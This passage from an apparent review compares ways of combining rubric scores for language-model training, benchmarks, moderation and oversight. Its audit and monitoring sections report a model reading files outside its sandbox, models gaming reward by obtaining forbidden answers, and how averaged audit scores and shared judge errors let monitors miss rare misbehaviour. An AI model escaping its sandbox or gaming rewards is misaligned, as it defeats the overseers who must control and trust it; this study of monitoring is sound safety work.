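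Under this rule, doing well on other items can't make up for missing an essential one. But if all of a policy's answers to a hard prompt miss an essential item, they all score zero, and training can't favour the ones that came closest. Yu and colleagues' full method, which also checks many items with a program, outperformed training on final answers alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. They don't report how much the zero rule contributed.

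A softer approach comes from Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*. A language model first draws a graph of which items depend on which. In the bicarbonate example, the rationale would depend on the dose. When one item depends on another, the formula reduces its mark:

adjusted mark = mark × [P + (1 − P) × r]

P is the adjusted mark, from 0 to 1, of the item that another item depends on, and r is the share of credit the dependent item keeps if P is 0. Lv and colleagues set r at 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an item that applies only when the other holds. Suppose the rationale depends strongly on the dose, and the judge gives the rationale 0.9. The rationale then keeps 0.83 if the dose's adjusted mark is 0.9, but only 0.25 if that mark is 0.1. A plain sum would count 0.9 in both cases.

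They trained two small models with this formula, with a plain sum, and with strict gating, which uses the same graph but gives an item no credit if its prerequisite fails. The table shows average scores on a medical, a writing and a legal benchmark.

| Formula | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gating | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph with partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

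Strict gating did worse than the plain sum on every benchmark, which seems to conflict with the success of conjunctive grouping. Judge errors could explain the difference. If an answer truly meets three items and the judge marks each one correctly 90 percent of the time, a program that requires all three will give credit only 73 percent of the time. With six items, the figure is 53 percent. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the judge considered each group as a whole, so errors on separate items couldn't compound. The benchmarks also differ, since Lv and colleagues' medical scores are closer to coverage than to appropriateness.

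Rewording the items produced over half of the graph's improvement. When Lv and colleagues wrote each condition into the text of the item that depended on it and then used a plain sum, the average score across both models was 70.2, compared with 66.5 for the original sum and 73.3 for the graph. The remaining three points come from the new formula itself. That gain depends on having the right graph, because a graph with randomly rearranged links did slightly worse than no graph.

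The study also included a blind comparison of 250 pairs of answers, in which people chose the graph-trained policy's answer in 73 percent of the pairs that weren't ties. They judged how well the answers fitted the rubric, not whether the medical or legal content was correct.

### Uneven scores and clipping

A formula can also keep the sum but change each item's weight. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps human-set weights for evaluation but shifts the training reward towards items that the current policy can learn from.

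Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* that equal weights don't give items equal influence when the judge's marks are continuous. They use the judge's confidence as the mark, with a large positive number for a confident yes and a large negative number for a confident no. An item that is easy for the judge to assess therefore moves the total more than a difficult one.

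Suppose the judge gives an easy item +12 if the answer meets it and −12 if it doesn't, and gives each of two harder items +3 or −3 in the same way. An answer that meets only the easy item scores 12 − 3 − 3 = 6. An answer that meets only the two harder items scores −12 + 3 + 3 = −6, so it ranks lower even though it meets more items.

Fan and colleagues first used the true labels to rescale every item to have the same influence. This made rankings less accurate, partly because it magnified the random errors on items where the judge was unsure. They clip extreme marks instead. For each prompt, a program splits all the marks into a low and a high cluster, finds the median of each, and moves any mark outside the range between them to the nearer median. In the example, the medians are −3 and +3. After clipping, the first answer totals −3 and the second +3, which puts them in the right order.

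They trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with three versions of the marks and scored it on WritingBench, with three runs each. The model scored 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on the raw marks, 48.5 with the marks converted to probabilities, and 52.2 with clipping. How a judge expresses its marks can therefore matter about as much as the formula that combines them. Met-or-not-met marks are guaranteed to give items equal influence only when every mark is correct, and in Fan and colleagues' data the items' influence still varied. These marks also ranked answers much less accurately, because so many answers tied.

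Those ranking tests defined the correct order by how many items each answer met. Clipping brings a total closer to that count, but it doesn't help when the count is misleading, such as when an answer meets six optional items and misses the essential one.

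## Oversight systems in use and mixed designs

Developers rarely rely only on formulas or only on holistic verdicts. The same company may score medical answers with a weighted checklist, ask professionals which of two reports they prefer overall, and run a monitor that alerts staff when a model behaves suspiciously. Some systems act on the score automatically, while others leave the decision to a person.

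### A formula for moderating requests

Moderation systems decide whether a language model should answer a request. Most are themselves language models, trained on labelled examples to return a verdict directly. *SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025; preprint 2024) splits the work between a model and a formula. Assuming an assistant complies with the request, the model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. It labels every effect by likelihood (low, medium or high), extent (four levels from minor to major) and timing (immediate or later).

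A separate formula turns the list into a score:

harmfulness = sum over all effects of (action weight × likelihood weight × extent weight × immediacy weight)

The formula subtracts benefits from harms but counts benefits for less. It has 28 adjustable weights, 16 of them for categories of harmful action such as defamation and self-harm. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, choosing the values between 0 and 1 that best reproduced the labels. Dawes's rule of 15 to 20 cases per cue would require 420 to 560 prompts for 28 weights, so 500 is about the minimum.

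Anyone can read the fitted weights and question them. Defamation has the largest weight of the 16 categories, ahead of harm to children. Unlikely effects have almost no weight. A benefit has less than 8 percent of the weight of a harm, so it takes about 13 benefits to offset one comparable harm. These values reflect the labels in one dataset, and a developer who disagrees with them can change them without retraining the language model. A service for children could give sexual content more weight, for example.

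The table compares the system with WildGuard, a trained classifier, and with GPT-4 giving a direct verdict. The scores are F1, out of 100.

| Test set | Prompts | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 | 78.2 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 84.5 |
| WildGuardTest, plain | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 | 93.4 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 | 81.6 |
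| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 | 100 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 | 100 |
| Average weighted by prompts | | 81.2 | 71.7 | 81.6 |
| Average with equal weights | | 86.6 | 87.0 | 89.6 |

Li and colleagues weight their average by the number of prompts in each set, which puts their system almost ten points ahead of WildGuard. That lead comes mostly from SORRY-Bench. WildGuard did better on the four smaller sets, and the two systems are level if every set counts equally. GPT-4's direct verdict beat the formula slightly on the prompt-weighted average and by three points on the equally weighted one. Part of its advantage came from reading requests written in simple ciphers, which is a difference in collecting evidence rather than combining it.

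None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the formula. The harms are listed by a pair of 8-billion-parameter models trained on 18.5 million harms, benefits and labels that larger models had generated. Testing the formula alone would require comparing its verdicts with overall verdicts from the same small models, based on the same lists. Generating the lists is also slow, taking about 6 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.2 seconds for WildGuard on the same hardware.

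Another weakness is that the formula adds effects without dividing by their number. The models that generated the training data named more than 10 affected parties per prompt on average, with 3 to 10 actions for each party and 3 to 7 effects for each action, or about 90 to 700 effects per prompt. A request can therefore score as more harmful just because the model listed more affected parties. The near-zero weight on unlikely effects limits this problem. Li and colleagues warn that summing harms and benefits won't be enough for safe decisions.

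OpenAI had already used a similar split in training, in the Rule-Based Rewards method it published in 2024. A language model assessed short statements about a reply to a sensitive request, such as whether the reply apologised or passed judgment on the user. A linear formula with fitted weights turned these assessments into a safety score. Training then added that score to the rating from a reward model, which had learned from human preferences to rate the reply as a whole. OpenAI reported an F1 of 97.1 on safety behaviour, compared with 91.7 for a policy trained on human safety feedback. The formula may not explain the gain, because the two policies also differed in who supplied the judgments.

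### Points and penalties for medical answers

HealthBench, which supplied many of the test scores in the training studies, is mechanical once a judge has marked the items. OpenAI built it with 262 doctors from 60 countries, who helped write 5,000 medical scenarios, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Each scenario has its own items, each worth between −10 and 10 points. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a language model marks each item as met or not met, and that the score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available. The benchmark averages these scores over all scenarios and raises a negative average to zero.

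Suppose three items are worth 10, 6 and 4 points, and a fourth deducts 8 points for recommending a harmful drug. An answer that meets the first three and also recommends the drug scores 12/20, or 0.60. An answer that meets only the 4-point item and recommends the drug scores −0.20. Negative points can therefore make a bad answer score lower than no answer. But an answer can still offset them by meeting other items, and they apply only to faults that a doctor thought to list.

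Longer answers tend to meet more items, so a later version, HealthBench Professional, deducts points for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − c × (characters − 2,000)

With c at 0.0000294, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cost about 1.5 points out of 100, and answers shorter than 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate. The adjustment reverses the order of two leading models:

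| HealthBench Professional | Before adjustment | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.9 | 57.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.4 | 59.1 |

The gaps imply that Claude's answers averaged about 5,500 characters and GPT's about 3,100. Both models ran without extended reasoning. Their ranking on this benchmark depends on a single constant, which applies equally to padding and to length that the patient needed.

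*MDIA* (2026) describes a medical question-answering system whose developers responded to the length penalty by shortening its answers. They found that answers of 2,000 to 3,000 characters had a mean rubric score of 0.68, while those under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 because they left out required points. Above 5,000 characters, the penalty outweighed the extra credit. The developers told the system to aim for 2,000 to 3,000 characters and to cut filler but never doses or warning signs. Average length fell from 4,383 to 2,789 characters, which reduces the penalty by about 4.7 points. It is less clear whether the answers improved, because the effect depended on which grader scored them. The penalty should encourage this kind of shortening, provided the cuts remove only filler.

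Other medical benchmarks give no partial credit. *InclusionMed* (2026), which compares several of them, reports that PhysicianBench counts a case as solved only if the model passes every checkpoint. A model that passes each of ten independent checkpoints 95 percent of the time would solve about 60 percent of cases under this rule, but would score 95 percent if it got credit for each checkpoint passed. The all-or-nothing score is more useful to someone who needs the whole job done, but it treats a near miss the same as a complete failure.

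### The rubric that did not penalise unnecessary tests

The choice of formula can also affect comparisons between AI and doctors. In a 2026 study in *Science*, Brodeur and colleagues reported that an AI model scored 89 percent on a set of patient-management cases, while physicians scored 34 percent. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the newsletter author allenlimd objects that the rubric rewarded listing things. One question, about a patient losing weight without trying to, offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for wrong or unnecessary tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis and asking whether the patient could afford food each earned one point.

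If most items are worth a point, a doctor who orders six well-chosen tests gets about a third of the credit, and a model that lists nearly everything gets nearly all of it. In a real clinic, the long list would cost money and expose the patient to needless procedures. One question in the set did give zero points for clinically wrong antibiotic choices. The critique is convincing that the score rewards long lists, but it doesn't establish how much of the 55-point gap the rubric caused. As allenlimd also points out, the physicians' scores came from an earlier publication with different graders.

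The AI's advantage was smaller in an experiment with 76 emergency patients, where two physicians worked on the same cases. At triage, the model put the right diagnosis first 67 percent of the time, against 55 and 50 percent for the physicians. By admission, the model did so 82 percent of the time, and the physicians 79 and 70 percent. The smaller gap fits the critique, but the task was different too, so the change of rubric may not explain it.

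A holistic rating doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Elsewhere in the study, graders gave each test plan a single overall score from 0 to 2. A plan with more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient who turned out to have Crohn's disease still received a 1, meaning "helpful". The graders were free to penalise the excess, but their scale mainly measured whether the plan would help.

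### Asking experts which piece of work is better

The main result of GDPval, another OpenAI benchmark, comes from pairwise comparisons rather than item scores. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected its 1,320 tasks, such as preparing a budget or a legal document, from professionals in 44 occupations. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

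This format suits work whose quality depends partly on layout, style and relevance, which are hard to list in advance. But a win rate doesn't show why models lost, so the researchers had to sort the experts' written reasons into groups. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall result, with 47.6 percent wins or ties, and did especially well on appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. A buyer who cares mainly about correct calculations might therefore rank GPT-5 higher.

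The experts often disagreed. Two experts agreed 71 percent of the time, counting a win against a tie as half agreement. An automated judge based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time. It did less well on the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because it favours its own family's output. Patwardhan and colleagues don't treat it as a full substitute for experts.

Other researchers have since turned GDPval into a test with implicit aggregation. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), the judge receives each task's rubric but returns one verdict on which piece of work is better. Three small judges agreed with one another 72 to 77 percent of the time. This figure measures agreement among models, so it doesn't show that the rubric brought their verdicts closer to the experts'.

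### Scores in audits and monitoring

Safety audits need to find kinds of behaviour that nobody has listed in advance, as well as known ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes an audit that produces both separate scores and an overall one. In each of about 4,100 sessions, an investigator model tries to provoke bad behaviour in a simulated scenario. A judge model then rates the transcript on several dozen dimensions, with a maximum score of 10 on each. Many are fairly specific, such as claiming to have finished an unfinished task. One is a catch-all for "misaligned behavior", which appears to be a separate holistic rating rather than a total of the others.

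The formula in this audit averages ratings across sessions. It works well for comparing models, which Anthropic considers the scores' main use, but it hides rare events. A single session with the worst possible rating raises the average by only 0.002 points. Outside testers, not the audit, found that Fable 5.1 had read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) in one of thousands of trials.

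The developer also uses raters that answer one yes-or-no question about each training episode, much like a single rubric item. One such question is whether the model earned reward by obtaining answers it shouldn't have had. In a large family of coding tasks, this happened in about 0.06 percent of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12 to 0.44 percent for earlier models.

People then decide what the scores mean. The audit put Mythos 5.1 slightly behind Claude Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour and ahead of two other recent models, and Anthropic released it. The company raised its estimate of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, not because of an audit score. During manual review, staff noticed that some training tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. They checked the rest and temporarily removed about half of the computer-use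 tasks from future training.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the model's actions and written reasoning whenever the model uses tools internally, and alerts staff who can stop the work. The monitor's judgment determines which cases staff see, and staff decide what to do. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as its predecessor.

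Some of OpenAI's tests use a stricter rule than averaging. When an automated attacker makes repeated attempts to get harmful help, the model passes only if it resists every one. This rule suits settings where an attacker needs only one success. A model that resists 99 percent of independent attempts would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37 percent of the time.

A monitor may also have to recognise a pattern that no single action reveals. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests this with 1,000 sequences of actions, half of which lead to something unethical. In one, an assistant publishes admissions criteria, revises the weights in the scoring rubric and discusses which applicants suit which faculty members. Each step is defensible on its own, but together they are preparation for favouring chosen applicants. Monitors see only the steps before the first openly unethical one, then return either a label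 or a single rating from 0 to 5.

Calling every sequence unethical would give an F1 of 0.67. People scored 0.91, although the researchers excluded the worst annotators. Gemma 3 27B, a general-purpose model, scored 0.84, while three specialised safety classifiers scored between 0.18 and 0.26. A formula that rated each step alone and summed the ratings would probably do poorly here, because the evidence lies in how the steps relate. It could do better if one of its cues described the whole sequence, such as "the steps all favour the same applicants", but someone would have to think of that cue. The study tested neither kind of formula.

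### Separate assessments before an overall judgment

In 2019, Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony published the Mediating Assessments Protocol, a way of combining the two procedures for strategic decisions such as whether to buy a company. The decision-makers first agree on a short list of questions that matter to the decision. They assess each one from facts, keeping the assessments as independent as possible. They discuss the case as a whole and make an overall judgment only when they have all the assessments in front of them. Postponing the holistic judgment is meant to stop an early impression from influencing everything else.

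The supporting evidence comes mainly from job interviews. In the 1950s, Kahneman designed an interview for Israeli army recruits in which interviewers rated six traits one at a time, then closed their eyes, imagined the recruit as a soldier and gave an overall rating. Kahneman later wrote that this rating predicted performance about as well as the sum of the six trait ratings, and that both did much better than the old unstructured interview. Rating the traits separately first seems to have improved the interviewers' intuition. The doctors in Sanders and colleagues' review may have benefited in the same way, but the later judgment did not clearly beat the formula in either case.

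For language models, the protocol is still largely a proposal. Furuhashi and colleagues had model judges mark a checklist before giving a verdict, with mixed results. Many such judges write the marks and the verdict in one response, so the assessments aren't independent. A system that followed the protocol more closely would mark each item in a separate request, then give the marks and the full answer to a fresh judge. Comparing that judge's verdicts with a plain sum of the same marks, on answers with trusted labels, would show whether the final judgment improves accuracy.

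### Formulas with a veto

A veto keeps the sum for ordinary differences in quality but lets certain faults override it. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) scores open-ended medical answers as

score = P/D if the answer has no safety-critical error, and 0 otherwise

where P is the points earned and D the points available. The benchmark also adjusts for length, but an answer with a critical error stays at zero however short it is. If the wrong dose counted as a critical error, the bicarbonate answer that scored 0.81 under the weighted sum would score 0.

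The judge can also apply a veto within a holistic rating. The scale for conversational quality in *PatientAgentBench* (2026) is cumulative, so an answer can reach a level only if it meets the requirements of every lower level. The judge must also give more weight to failures in conveying critical health information. These rules are written down, but the judge has to enforce them, and nobody can confirm from the rating alone that it did.

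Whether a veto helps depends on how often it is wrong. Suppose a judge checks for ten kinds of critical error and wrongly flags each kind in 2 percent of faultless answers. If those mistakes are independent, about 18 percent of faultless answers will score zero. A person could review each veto before it takes effect if vetoes are rare. Training produces too many answers for that, and strict gating did worse than a plain sum in Lv and colleagues' experiments. Vetoes are therefore easier to justify as a way to express priorities than as a way to improve accuracy. Setting dangerous answers to zero reflects what a benchmark's designers care about, but it doesn't establish that the benchmark's rankings predict harm to patients any better.

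### A second look at what the formula passes

A formula could also make the first decision, with a holistic judge then reading only the outputs that pass. The judge could reject these outputs but could not pass one that the formula had failed. This design targets the formula's main weakness, which is that it misses serious faults that none of its items cover. It is also a limited form of override, and letting people override a formula usually made their predictions worse.

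Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are dangerous. The formula rejects 40 of them, along with 50 good answers, and passes the remaining 910. The holistic judge then catches 5 of the 10 dangerous answers that got through, but also rejects 3 percent of the 900 good ones, or 27. Adding the judge is worthwhile if missing a dangerous answer is more than 5.4 times as bad as rejecting a good one, which is much more likely to hold for medical advice than for restaurant recommendations. Experts could also check a sample of the judge's rejections without much work.

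The evidence for this design is indirect. Monitoring systems usually work in the opposite order: a model flags cases and a person examines them, so nobody looks closely at most of the unflagged cases. Anthropic's experts read hundreds of transcripts chosen in various ways, which may cover some of that gap. The sandbox incident suggests that a second group of testers can find what the first missed, although the second group ran different tests instead of rereading the same transcripts.

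A second judge also adds less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges can share even a classifier's most confident errors. Before relying on the design, developers could measure this overlap by taking answers that would otherwise pass, planting dangerous faults that no rubric item mentions, and counting how many of those answers the second judge rejects.
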